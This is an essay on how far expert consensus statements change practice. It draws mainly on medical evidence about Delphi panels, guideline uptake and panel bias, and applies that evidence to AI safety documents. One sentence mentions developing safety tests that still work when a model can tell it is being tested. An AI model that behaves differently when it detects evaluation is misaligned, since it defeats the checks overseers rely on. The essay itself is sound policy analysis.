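# How reliably expert consensus statements on AI safety shape later practice

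## Consensus statements in medicine and in AI safety

A consensus statement is a document that sets out what a group of experts agrees is true or should be done. Doctors have written such statements for decades, on questions like when to operate on a blocked artery or how to treat early breast cancer. More recently, researchers, companies and governments have produced many similar documents on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Medical researchers have also measured whether doctors change what they do after a statement is published.

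*Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Sanderson and colleagues, 1998), a review for Britain's National Health Service, points out that few areas of health care have enough rigorous research to settle what a doctor should do, so someone has to use judgment. A consensus group avoids the difficulty of choosing a single best expert. It also brings more knowledge, its members challenge each other, and its view carries more weight with the people whose behaviour it hopes to change. Even where good trials exist, a panel may still have to weigh them against cost, fairness and what patients want, as *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024) notes.

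Experts want a consensus statement to be correct and to be followed. On correctness, Murphy and colleagues write that consensus development is "not a scientific method for creating new knowledge", and a group can pool its ignorance as easily as its wisdom. Whether a statement is followed is harder to check, because that depends on what other people do after the panel has finished.

### How a panel reaches its text

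Most groups reach agreement through open discussion, as a committee or a jury does. But only one person can speak at a time, senior people dominate, and members go along with the majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people went along with others' wrong answers even about the lengths of lines. Formal methods are designed to keep the benefits of a group while limiting social pressure. Medicine mainly uses three: the Delphi study, the nominal group and the consensus conference. In each, the panelists are the people whose judgment counts towards the agreed text.

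A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds, in which experts rate items anonymously, see the group's answers and may revise their own. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s to forecast new technologies. McMillan, King and Tully (2016), in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*, describe the usual sequence. The organisers first choose a panel, often of about fifteen people. Niederberger and Spranger (2020), in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, found panels of three to 731. In the classic version, the first questionnaire asks open questions, and the organisers turn the answers into statements. Many organisers now skip that round and take the statements from published research. Each panelist rates every statement, often on a scale from 1 to 9, and may add a comment. The organisers then send the statements out again with the panelist's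 own rating, the panel's median rating and a selection of the comments, and the panelist may keep or change each rating.

Most studies stop after two or three rounds because panelists drop out and even two rounds can take a month or more. Before the first round, the organisers should set an agreement threshold, which defines how much agreement counts as consensus. One common rule accepts a statement when its median rating is 7 or higher, unless a third or more of the panel rated it at the opposite end of the scale. The accepted statements make up the final text. Because responses are anonymous, nobody can ask a dissenter to explain her rating, so Murphy and colleagues advise organisers to circulate the panelists' reasons along with the ratings.

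A nominal group is a structured meeting in which experts rate items privately, discuss them and rate them again. In its original form, the panelists also supply the items. A facilitator puts one or two questions to a small group, and McMillan and colleagues pass on the advice to include at most seven people. Everyone writes down ideas in silence for up to twenty minutes. The facilitator then collects one idea from each person in turn, without debate, until nobody has any left. The group discusses the ideas only after this, one at a time, so that the first or loudest proposal cannot dominate the meeting. Each panelist privately ranks a handful of ideas, typically giving five points to the best and one to the fifth, and the facilitator adds up the points. Some groups then discuss the totals and vote again.

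Writers of clinical guidelines mostly use a RAND variant. Panelists rate a list of clinical situations at home, meet to discuss the collated ratings, and rate the list again in private. Its developers called the method a modified Delphi, while Murphy and colleagues class it as a nominal group, and both names appear in the medical literature.

A consensus conference is a public meeting after which a panel writes a statement based on the evidence it heard. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held its first in 1977. About ten panelists listen to outside experts, sometimes for several days, and both the panelists and the audience ask questions. The panel then withdraws, and a chair leads the discussion until the panel has a text. Members who cannot agree may add a minority view. The panel uses no individual private ratings or numerical decision rule, so its members are subject to the pressures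 of open discussion.

### Five kinds of document on AI

Documents on AI safety differ in who supports them and what they propose. Newspapers tend to report them all as what the experts think, though some clearly are not.

Principle documents set out general norms. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 are a well-known example, and many others followed. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports that at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles or values.

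*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists what scientists should study and what funders should pay for. It came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Huawei. One of its priorities is to develop safety tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. The contributors call the result a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". Even so, they write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms".

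The process behind the Singapore texts was looser than a Delphi study. For the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the organisers started from existing research agendas and revised the draft over several rounds of written and spoken feedback from participants. This is closer to how an ordinary committee works, though on a very large scale.

Evidence reports, such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summarise what researchers know. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and neither it nor the report endorses any policy. This makes the report's effect hard to measure, because readers cannot comply with a finding until someone else turns it into a recommendation.

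Public calls for action are short texts that people sign. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits that no AI developer or user may cross. Its organisers list more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour). Many are economists, diplomats or former ministers with no background in AI. Signatories can only accept or reject the whole text, so the signatures show how many people support the general demand, but not which specific limits they would support. The organisers give examples of possible red lines but endorse none of them.

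Voluntary commitments, such as those that leading AI developers made to the White House in 2023, are public promises that companies can break without legal penalty. They are not expert consensus, because the signatories are firms with customers, rivals and shareholders, and they sign what their management is willing to promise.

Commitments still matter here because they may help put expert ideas into practice. One such idea is the risk threshold, a level of danger at which a developer must stop or add safeguards. The organisers of the Red Lines call cite major companies' support for red lines at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and they want governments to build on such commitments and enforce them. A post on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, connects the same idea to the first Singapore Consensus. But the companies expressed their support in Seoul a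 year before the scientists met in Singapore. The overlap shows that the idea was circulating, but not who took it from whom.

### From the text to a result

*The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance* (Pathman et al., 1996) gives the standard account of how a published statement comes to benefit patients. Doctors must hear of a recommendation, agree with it, decide to act on it, and then do so when the occasion arises, and they can drop out at any step. The account comes from a survey about two national vaccine recommendations, sent to 3,014 American family doctors and paediatricians, two thirds of whom replied.

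| Step | Hepatitis B vaccine for all infants | Newer (acellular) whooping cough vaccine for the fourth and fifth doses |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of it | 98.4% | 89.8% |
| Agreed with it | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| Had decided to act on it | 77.7% | 46.3% |
| Regularly acted on it | 30.1% | 35.2% |

Almost every doctor knew about the hepatitis B recommendation, but fewer than a third followed it, so publicity was not the problem. The largest drop was between deciding to follow it and doing so, whereas for the whooping cough vaccine many doctors who agreed had never decided to change. About 11 percent took up the hepatitis B recommendation without agreeing with it, which is why the second figure in that column is lower than the third. These figures come from doctors' own answers to a questionnaire, so the true rates of action may well have been lower.

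Later research found the same pattern more widely. *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (Mickan, Burls and Glasziou, 2011) reviewed 11 studies covering 29 recommendations and found losses at every step, with a median of 34 percent of doctors or cases remaining at the end. For drugs, most of the loss came between deciding to follow a recommendation and acting on it. For the general management of a condition, it came earlier, between hearing about a recommendation and agreeing with it. *Why don't physicians follow clinical practice guidelines*, a review of 120 surveys, sorted 293 possible barriers into gaps in knowledge, attitudes such as doubt or habit, and outside obstacles that stop a willing doctor. More than half of those surveys had looked at only one type of barrier.

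The fourth step deserves the most attention. It is measured by uptake, the share of cases in which the people addressed do what the statement recommends. The fifth step is a change in outcomes, which even full uptake doesn't guarantee, because the advice may be bad. For example, an AI company could run every safety test that a panel recommends and still miss a serious fault.

Uptake alone does not show that a statement changed practice. Suppose that 40 percent of hospitals use a treatment before a panel recommends it and 60 percent use it two years later. If use was already climbing and would have reached 55 percent anyway, the recommendation accounts for only 5 of the 20 percentage points. Influence here means the difference between uptake after a statement and what uptake would have been on the same date without it. Researchers cannot observe the second figure, so they have to estimate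 it from the earlier trend or from a comparable group that the statement did not reach.

The estimate matters because the trial that convinces a medical panel also convinces doctors who read the journals. In AI, company staff help write some of the consensus statements, so a match between a statement and practice may mean only that the panel wrote down what companies already did.

### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

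Researchers can study how a medical recommendation changes practice because many thousands of clinicians in the same profession see similar cases. They can count vaccinations before and after a recommendation and compare regions. Only a few competing companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. If there were six, one company changing its mind would shift uptake by about 17 percentage points, and a statement that reached all six would leave no comparison group. Parts of their practice are also secret, so an outsider may not know what a company did before or after a statement. Companies also face more competitive pressure than doctors do. A doctor who follows a guideline loses little to a colleague who ignores it, but a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a competitor.

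The small number of AI firms helps adoption in one respect, because a few phone calls would reach every relevant firm and one decision by a company's leaders can change practice throughout it. For these reasons, adoption rates from medicine are a poor guide to the rate to expect in AI. Findings about how panels reach agreement should apply better to AI, since panelists in both fields are open to the same pressures.

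Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, has made the most developed case that the comparison fails. He argues that AI development lacks four things that make principles work in medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty of loyalty, while developers in private companies answer first to shareholders. Doctors can also learn what a good doctor does from their profession's long history. Ethics committees, professional boards and detailed codes give them tested ways to turn a principle into a rule for a particular case. Finally, doctors can lose their licence, whereas an engineer expelled from a professional society can keep working.

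Without these supports, Mittelstadt thinks, agreement on a word like "fairness" hides disagreement about what it requires, and developers can improve their reputation by signing up without giving anything up. He cites a study in which the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, had little effect on software engineers' everyday decisions. He also cites a meta-analysis of professional codes, which found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless organisations built it into their culture and enforced it. This second finding is the most useful part of the case because it concerns codes in any line of work and so does not depend on whether medicine is a special case.

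Much of the reply comes from Mittelstadt's own history of medicine, in which doctors did not start out with these institutions. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated. Medical schools and ethics committees took up the principles that came out of these abuses, which gave doctors a common language for bad conduct that no rule yet covered. AI principles might have a similar effect. Engineers who already regard outside testing as part of their job will resist less when a law requires it.

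Mittelstadt allows for this. He would call the principled approach a success if it led to regulation with clear duties towards users, and since he wrote, the European Union has passed an AI Act that places legal duties on some developers. His argument also applies most strongly to broad principle documents, and much less to a text that specifies an action and a date. Still, the reply describes a route that AI developers could take, and offers little evidence that they are taking it. That route took medicine more than a century, and even with all four supports, the doctors in Mickan and colleagues' review had a median of 34 percent.

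## How far medical practice moved after a consensus statement

The National Institutes of Health held consensus conferences to bring medical research into ordinary practice sooner. By 1983 its panels had issued at least two dozen statements, but nobody knew whether the statements had changed how patients were treated. The RAND Corporation investigated this question in hospitals.

### Four conferences and 2,770 patients

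*Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment* (Kanouse, Brook and colleagues, 1989) reports the whole evaluation, which covered how well the NIH had publicised its statements and what doctors knew, thought and did. To study practice, the RAND team checked the medical records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington State against 12 recommendations from four panels, on surgery for early breast cancer, laboratory tests on breast tumours, caesarean births and coronary bypass surgery. The records covered the 24 months before each conference and 13 to 24 months after it. Using records avoids the main weakness of the vaccine survey by Pathman's team, which relied on doctors' descriptions of their own behaviour.

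The NIH had moderate success in reaching the right doctors, but its conferences mostly failed to change what doctors did. *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns*, by the physician Harold Sox, gives the figures for four of the recommendations. Each column covers one year of care.

| Recommendation | Year starting 24 months before the conference | Year starting 12 months before | Year starting 9 months after |
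|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the breast and the lymph nodes of the armpit in early breast cancer | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| Test every primary breast tumour for oestrogen receptors | 54% | 78% | 86% |
| Let low-risk women who have had a caesarean attempt a vaginal birth | 6% | 11% | 29% |
| X-ray the heart's arteries at the first admission for unstable angina (worsening chest pain) | 14% | 29% | 24% |

Uptake was still below half in the year after the conference for six of the 11 criteria that Sox counts. Sox also reports that uptake across the full set rose throughout the three periods, but more slowly after the conferences than before.

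RAND's separate analysis of the 573 breast cancer patients, *Changing Practice Patterns in the Management of Primary Breast Cancer* (1990), examined another of the panel's recommendations, that surgeons do the biopsy first, discuss the options with the patient, and operate on another day. Surgeons used this two-step procedure no more often after the conference. The same records showed that doctors had explicitly recorded the stage of the cancer before surgery for only 4 percent of the patients, so there was plenty about their care that a panel might have improved.

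Doctors' unawareness of the programme explains only a small part of the failure. In RAND's national survey, reported in Kaluzny's *Dissemination and Impact of Consensus Development Statements*, 41 percent of American physicians knew the programme existed, with cancer specialists the most familiar and family doctors the least. Doctors who had heard of the breast cancer conference followed its recommendations more often than those who hadn't, but RAND traced this to differences between the two groups that existed before the conference. Doctors who keep up with the literature hear about panels, and they also tend to practise already as panels advise.

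### Telling an effect from a trend

Comparing uptake before and after a consensus statement can easily give the wrong answer if uptake was already changing. Suppose that 40, 42 and 44 percent of patients receive a treatment in the three years before a panel recommends it, and 46 percent receive it in the year after. The average for the earlier years is 42 percent, so the statement seems to have added 4 percentage points. But uptake was already rising by 2 points a year, so the best forecast for the fourth year without the statement was also 46 percent, and the statement's estimated influence is zero.

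A simple before-and-after comparison can also understate a statement's effect. If a country's caesarean rate climbs from 18 to 19 to 20 percent and then stays at 20 after a statement calling for fewer caesareans, the comparison shows no improvement. But the rate would have reached 21 percent if the trend had continued, so the statement may have prevented one caesarean in every hundred births.

This changes how to read RAND's table. The midpoints of the first two periods were 12 months apart, while those of the second and third were about 21 months apart. If the earlier pace had continued, breast removal with the armpit nodes would have reached about 88 percent, but it reached 84. The heart X-ray would have reached 55 percent, but it fell to 24. A straight-line forecast for the oestrogen-receptor test exceeds 100 percent, so it can't be used, but uptake rose by 24 points between the first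 two periods and by only 8 over the longer gap that followed. Sox treats this test as the one case where a conference seems to have made a difference, because uptake afterwards was significantly higher than over the whole period before. In the invented example, the same comparison showed a 4-point effect that wasn't real.

The recommendation on vaginal birth seems more likely to have had a real effect. Uptake reached 29 percent, compared with the roughly 20 percent that the earlier trend predicted. RAND's before-and-after test could not distinguish the rise from chance, presumably because few women in the sample qualified, and a trend line drawn through two points is weak evidence. Still, if any of the four conferences changed practice, it was probably the 1980 caesarean conference. RAND's researchers had also singled it out, but for its success in reaching doctors. According to Baratz, in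 *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program*, they thought it succeeded because it addressed a kind of care that doctors already saw as a problem and because nobody else had pulled the evidence together.

Ten hospitals in one state are a small sample for judging a national programme, and Kaluzny warns against generalising from them. In *The Consensus Development Program*, Sherman, Potosky and colleagues (1992) later used far wider data, from the National Cancer Institute's tumour registries, to examine the NIH's June 1987 conference on prostate cancer. They asked the right question, whether the share of eligible patients getting the recommended treatments grew faster after the conference than before it, and found that it did not. Several of the team worked for the NIH, so they had no obvious reason to want that answer.

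A researcher needs at least two measurements from before the statement, and preferably more, to correct for a trend that was already under way. A company that had been adding safety tests to its AI models every year would show a gain after almost any statement on testing. An outsider who began counting on the day of publication could not tell whether the statement had contributed.

### What Ontario's obstetricians reported and what they did

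In 1986 a national consensus conference in Canada recommended that doctors perform fewer caesareans. Its statement was widely distributed and nationally endorsed. Jonathan Lomas, a health policy researcher at McMaster University, and colleagues surveyed hospitals and obstetricians in Ontario before and after the statement's release, and published the results in 1989.

The questionnaire showed that between 87 and 94 percent of obstetricians knew about the statement, and 82.5 to 85 percent agreed with it. A third of the obstetricians and hospitals said they had changed their practice because of it. Obstetricians also reported that, among women who had already had one caesarean, the share having another had fallen from 72.2 to 61.1 percent.

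Lomas and colleagues then looked at the hospitals' discharge data. Actual caesarean rates were 15 to 49 percent higher than the rates the obstetricians had reported, and the upward trend of earlier years had changed only slightly.

The obstetricians may well have sincerely believed they were following the statement. They got 67 percent of the answers right when tested on its recommendations, and a doctor who half-remembers a guideline can think she is following it. Their high level of agreement with the statement is weak evidence that it influenced them, because they already held views in line with its recommendations before it came out, and they went on operating much as before. Lomas's team concluded that a guideline may make doctors more willing to consider changing, but that rapid change is unlikely unless someone also adds incentives or removes disincentives, preferably at the local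 level.

This finding should apply to AI better than medicine's adoption rates do, because it concerns how people describe their own conduct after agreeing with a recommendation. A developer's report that it follows an agreed safety practice is like the questionnaire, and a record that someone else can check would be like the discharge data.

Swedish doctors described less change. Kaluzny reports that 86 to 94 percent of the doctors one Swedish conference was meant to reach had heard of it, but only about 7 to 10 percent said it had led to some change in their practice. Even if all of those doctors were right, about nine in ten had not changed their practice because of it.

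### Why publication alone does so little

*Words without action* (Lomas, 1991) reviewed the evaluations then available and found little or no evidence that consensus recommendations led to action. The Dutch programme had more success than most. Lomas argues that sending out a statement can work alone when doctors are already receptive, the timing is right, the source is credible and the message fits their daily work, but that these conditions seldom all hold at once.

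Lomas developed the explanation two years later in *Retailing Research* (1993), which describes three ways of getting research into practice. In the oldest, researchers publish and leave doctors to read, judge and apply the results. This demands a lot of doctors, and only about 30 percent of them look at the methods of the studies they read. Consensus statements and guidelines belong to the second way, in which a respected body reviews the evidence and broadcasts a summary. By 1991 the American Medical Association had listed over 1,200 practice guidelines, and more than 300 were being added each year. Lomas thinks such summaries inform more doctors and make them more receptive to the research. But he considers it a mistake to assume that doctors will act on the information once they have it, because they don't make decisions in isolation.

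The text competes with other influences on doctors. Colleagues have their own habits and opinions. Hospital administrators decide what equipment and data a doctor has, while insurers and governments set the fees. Patients make requests, and drug companies, which Lomas considers the most skilled at this kind of persuasion, send salespeople. His third way, coordinated implementation, is to send the same recommendation through as many of these channels as possible. This approach fits the Ontario result, where information and agreement were both plentiful. Its drawback, which doctors notice at once, is that it limits their freedom to decide for themselves.

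In Norway, the average number of scans per woman fell after a consensus conference on ultrasound in pregnancy. Researchers had compared recommendations with actual practice in three countries, and Kaluzny found an effect only in Norway. But Norway's Health Directorate had endorsed the statement as the national guideline, and Kaluzny suspects that the endorsement may have mattered more than the conference.

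### What happens when someone follows up

Lomas and colleagues next tested two ways of promoting the caesarean guideline in a randomised trial published in 1991. It involved 76 physicians at 16 community hospitals and 3,552 women who had previously had a caesarean. In one group of hospitals, the researchers audited the doctors' records against the guideline and reported the results to them. In another, a local opinion leader (a doctor whom colleagues regard as credible and trustworthy) taught the others about the guideline. The remaining hospitals only received it by mail.

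After 24 months, audit and feedback had made no difference. Hospitals with an opinion leader had a 46 percent higher rate of attempted vaginal births than the mail-only group, and an 85 percent higher rate of successful ones. These increases are relative, so if 20 in every 100 women attempted a vaginal birth in the mail-only group, 29 would have done so in the opinion-leader group. The overall caesarean rate fell only in the opinion-leader group, and women there left hospital sooner. The researchers found no harm to patients from either method.

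A larger trial tested a similar approach on a statement from the NIH itself. Steroids given to a woman who is about to deliver early help her baby's lungs mature. Doctors had trial evidence for this but seldom acted on it. *Current Bibliographies in Medicine*, prepared for the NIH's 1994 conference on the treatment, cites reports from about 500 centres in which only 12 to 18 percent of women delivering very small premature babies received it. The conference recommended steroids, and *Methods to encourage the use of antenatal corticosteroid therapy for fetal maturation* (1999), a trial led by Laura Leviton, randomly divided 27 major hospitals into two groups. Fourteen got only the usual publicity, which was publication of the recommendations and an endorsement by the obstetricians' professional college. The other 13 also got a year-long campaign, in which an influential physician and a nurse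 coordinator at each hospital gave lectures, put reminders in patients' charts, led discussions of imaginary cases, and monitored what doctors did and told them the results.

The researchers read an average of 130 records per hospital from the year before the recommendations and 122 from the year after. The campaign significantly raised the odds that an eligible woman would get steroids. AHCPR, the US government agency that announced the result, also credited the campaign in its press release, *Quality Improvement Campaign Increases Use of Steroids to Reduce Complications* (1999).

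Random assignment controls for trends in use, because they would have affected both groups similarly. However, every hospital in both trials received the recommendations, so the trials measure the effect of the follow-up but not of the text itself. For steroids, a before-and-after comparison would not isolate the text's effect either. Doctors were already using the treatment more before the panel met, according to *Increasing use of antenatal corticosteroid therapy between 1990 and 1993* (1997), a study of more than 17,000 very small babies at 94 institutions.

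The wider evidence that a panel can change practice through keen local doctors is less encouraging than the two trials might suggest. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) is the standing review of this method. An early review of eight such trials found some improvement in six of the seven that measured doctors' practice, but only two had results that were both statistically significant and large enough to matter to a clinician. The clearest benefit to patients came from the Canadian caesarean trial. Much later, a review of ways to encourage vaginal birth after a caesarean found only three studies that met its standards. The Canadian trial was the only one of them to test opinion leaders, so its famous result had gone a quarter of a century without a proper replication.

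Researchers have studied audit and feedback far more. *Audit and feedback*, a 2026 review by Cochrane, the international medical evidence network, covers 292 randomised studies. In the studies that compared audit and feedback with no audit, it raised the share of patients getting the recommended care by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median gain was only 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the measured practices did not improve at all. The average is higher because it gives more weight to larger studies and because some programmes did very well. If 34 percent of doctors follow a guideline, the median in the review by Mickan and colleagues, the average gain would bring that to about 40 percent.

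The differences between feedback programmes are more useful than their average effect. Feedback worked better when it was about the individual doctor rather than the team, compared the doctor with the best performers rather than the average, and included a plan for improvement. It also worked better when a respected local colleague delivered it, which suggests that combining the two arms of the Canadian trial would have had a larger effect than either alone. Doctors who performed poorly at the start improved most. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers. These patterns come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, and the reviewers judged 39 percent of the studies to be at high risk of bias, so the patterns are ideas for programme designers to test more than established facts.

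The effects of education and reminders depend heavily on how organisers use them. More than half of the groups in the Cochrane studies received some teaching along with the audit, and many received reminders. Programmes with more of these additions tended to have larger effects. Education on its own has a poorer record. *Evidence-based strategies for implementing guidelines in obstetrics*, a systematic review, concludes that teaching aimed at doctors is generally ineffective, and that opinion leaders and one-to-one educational visits have mixed effects. An older overview of reviews up to 1995 found that merely distributing information was also generally ineffective. *No magic bullets*, a review of 102 trials of conferences, visits, opinion leaders, audits and reminders, concludes that none of these methods is a sure way to improve practice.

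A gain of a few percentage points can still be worthwhile. In a country where 100,000 patients a year need a treatment, a gain of 6 points means 6,000 more people receive it each year. But somebody has to pay for the time spent reading records or for a respected doctor's time, and few consensus panels have a budget for anything beyond printing and publicity.

### The case for the defence

This research may have stopped counting too soon, since habits formed over a career may take longer than a year or two to change. Canada's later figures give this objection some support. *Declining cesarean section rates* (Millar, Nair and Wadhera, 1996) used hospital records to follow the country's births from 1979 to 1993. Caesareans fell from almost 20 per 100 deliveries in 1987 to 18 in 1993. A major reason, according to the paper, was a steady increase in vaginal births after a previous caesarean, which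 the 1986 statement had recommended. *Cesarean-Section* (Soliman and Burrows, 1993) compared more than 4,000 births in 1982 at two hospitals in Hamilton, Ontario, with a similar number in 1990. Doctors offered women with a previous caesarean a vaginal birth 93 percent more often in the later year.

The rate did turn at roughly the right time, but it is harder to say whether the statement caused this. The Hamilton study compares a year four years before the conference with a year four years after it, so it can't show when the change began. A specialist at the Canadian Institute for Health Information told CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that doctors had been encouraging women who had had a caesarean to try a vaginal birth since the early 1980s. The NIH's 1980 panel had already recommended it. The gain also did not last. By 2001–02 caesareans accounted for 22.5 percent of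 hospital births, as vaginal births after a caesarean became less common again. Mothers were also older by then, and more of them were having twins or triplets. A longer follow-up allows more time for a statement to affect practice, but it also makes that effect harder to separate from other causes.

Sox raises a related difficulty. Medical practice changes in line with research, but investigators usually fail to connect a change to a particular publication. Surgeons gave up the old radical mastectomy, for example, and hospitals that once kept patients for three weeks after an uncomplicated heart attack came to send them home after one. Harvey Fineberg, whose work Sox describes, looked at 28 studies of whether clinical research had altered practice and could use only ten. The others lacked before-and-after figures or concerned research with no clear lesson for doctors. Only two of the ten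 offered strong evidence of influence, and both were studies of randomised trials, the most persuasive evidence medicine has. By that standard, the record of consensus statements looks less like a special failure. Perhaps each statement adds a little to a general shift, but too little for a before-and-after study to detect. If so, we cannot use such studies to tell a statement that helped from one that made no difference.

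The choice of topics may also have lowered the figures. Three quarters of the breast cancer patients in RAND's sample were already having the recommended operation two years before the conference, so the panel had little room to change practice. Kanouse and colleagues advised the NIH to find out what doctors were doing before it picked a topic. But topic choice doesn't explain all of the poor results. Surgeons could have adopted the two-step procedure much more widely but didn't, and use of the heart X-ray fell by 5 points when it could have risen by 70.

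Some defenders point to clear successes. According to a 1993 article in Health Progress, a magazine for Catholic hospitals in the United States, standards from the American Society of Anesthesiologists on monitoring patients during surgery enabled Massachusetts hospitals to reduce injuries from lack of oxygen by 54 percent. This is better evidence than uptake because it measures harm to patients. A fall of that size is also hard to attribute entirely to an existing trend, though better oxygen monitors were spreading through operating rooms in the same years. Hospitals could buy, install and check what the standards required, and anaesthetists already wanted to catch any shortage of oxygen. Habit, fees and patients' wishes were much smaller obstacles here than they were to reducing caesareans.

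Low uptake is a failure only if the advice was good. Lomas concedes that doctors may consider a recommendation and correctly decide that it would not help their patients. In 1984, the NIH's panel on cholesterol recommended a lower-fat diet for everyone over the age of two. According to Baratz, critics protested that the panel had relied on a trial in men at high risk of heart disease, which they said could not justify advice to a whole population, including children. Doctors who ignored the panel would have lowered its measured uptake, but they might have been right to ignore it.

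## Who is chosen to sit on the panel

The quality of a panel's advice depends partly on its members. Organisers can ask surgeons or family doctors to judge an operation, and company engineers or outside researchers to judge a safety test. Medical researchers have tested how such choices change a panel's statement, but they know much less about whether the choices change later practice.

### Sixteen panels built to order

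Rosalind Raine, Andrew Hutchings and colleagues tested the question experimentally in England. They convened 16 nominal groups of about eleven people each to rate antidepressants and three psychological therapies as treatments for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. English doctors had no national guideline for these conditions and often treated them in ways the research did not support.

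Half of the groups contained only general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors), and half mixed GPs with mental health professionals. Half received a systematic review of the research. Half assumed the National Health Service's actual resources, and the rest assumed ideal ones. Each of the eight combinations of these conditions had two groups. Panelists rated the treatments from 1 to 9 before and after a meeting, as in the RAND variant.

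| What the researchers varied | Ratings | Disagreement within groups | Fit with the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPs alone, or GPs with mental health professionals | The two professions favoured different treatments | No significant effect | Better in GP-only groups |
| Literature review or none | With a review, ratings rose about 0.16 points more between rounds | No significant effect | Better with a review |
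| Real or ideal resources | Women rated treatments higher under ideal resources, but men did not | No significant effect | No effect |

Profession made the largest difference to the ratings, much larger than age or sex. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) analysed the 16 groups together with four larger ones that worked entirely by post, 346 people in all. GPs initially rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did. GPs were slightly keener on antidepressants.

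Discussion narrowed these gaps but did not close them. A panelist who began one point above the group's median typically came down by about 0.3 points, so the first ratings, made before the meeting, still predicted much of the final result. Including the other profession in the group made no significant difference to how far people moved. An organiser therefore can't rely on the meeting to correct for an unbalanced panel.

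In *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005) measured how far members' ratings lay from their group's median and found no sign that mixed groups disagreed more. They had only eight groups of each kind, so they could have missed a modest difference. Still, close agreement seems to be poor evidence that the organisers chose the panel well.

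The groups agreed with the research evidence in only 51 percent of 192 clinical scenarios. They agreed more often when the evidence matched what clinicians already believed, which suggests that panelists partly used the research to confirm their views. Supplying a literature review helped, and it is one of the easiest improvements an organiser can make.

The better fit of the GP-only groups conflicts with the usual advice to mix specialties. Perhaps the mental health professionals already held firmer opinions about treatments they provided, though the experiment did not test this. The researchers also recruited at random, whereas members of most guideline panels are chosen for their reputation in the subject. Only 5.8 percent of the GPs and 15.5 percent of the mental health professionals invited to the meetings took part, and people who accept such invitations may be unusual. Carpenter and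 colleagues warn that the results may not apply to illnesses with a clear physical cause. Questions about AI safety have more in common with chronic fatigue than with those illnesses, since the research is thin and experts dispute what the problem is.

Chance also matters when a panel is small. *A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* (2006), from the same research programme, gives reliability scores on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between panels and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The nominal groups scored 0.41 and 0.65, and the postal Delphi groups scored 0.88 and 0.89. The postal groups were about four times as large, so their size may explain much of the difference. If one or two different people had accepted an invitation to a panel of eleven, some of the recommendations could have changed.

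### People favour what they do

The pattern in the English experiment is common. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared members of the same panel and 30 that compared whole panels. Practitioners who perform a procedure tend to rate it as appropriate more often than those who don't. Panelists whose own work will be judged by a set of performance criteria are more critical of those criteria than other panelists. The reviewers found no clear pattern by country, and little general evidence that any characteristic other than specialty matters.

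Doctors from different specialties can disagree about enough cases to affect many patients. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a set of standards from an American advisory body, cites a study of six surgical procedures. Depending on the procedure, primary care doctors considered surgery inappropriate in 10 to 42 percent of the cases that specialists who performed it considered appropriate. In five studies that compared single-specialty with mixed panels, the mixed panels were generally more cautious.

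Hutchings and Raine prefer mixed panels because they can consider a wider range of opinion. This is sensible, but it doesn't show that mixed panels are more often right, and in their own experiment the GP-only groups were closer to the evidence. A mixed panel at least makes it harder for one profession to present its habits as everyone's view.

Both findings about specialty apply to AI. Company staff resemble the people whose work the criteria will judge, so they would probably object more to strict testing rules. Safety researchers resemble the surgeons, because they are recommending their own work when they write that governments and companies should spend more on safety research. They may well be right, but economists or hospital managers with the same evidence might have ranked the priorities differently.

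### Money and recommendations

A panelist has a conflict of interest when something she stands to gain might improperly affect her judgment. Payments from drug companies are the most familiar kind. The Institute of Medicine also counts intellectual conflicts, such as having published research that a recommendation would support.

Financial ties to industry are very common among medical guideline authors. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 12 studies. In those that reported an overall figure, between 56 and 87 percent of guideline authors had some tie to industry. In one survey, 7 percent of guideline authors thought their own ties had influenced their conclusions, while 19 percent thought ties had influenced their colleagues' recommendations. This gap suggests that some panelists underestimate the influence of their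 own ties, which is a reason not to rely on their assurances.

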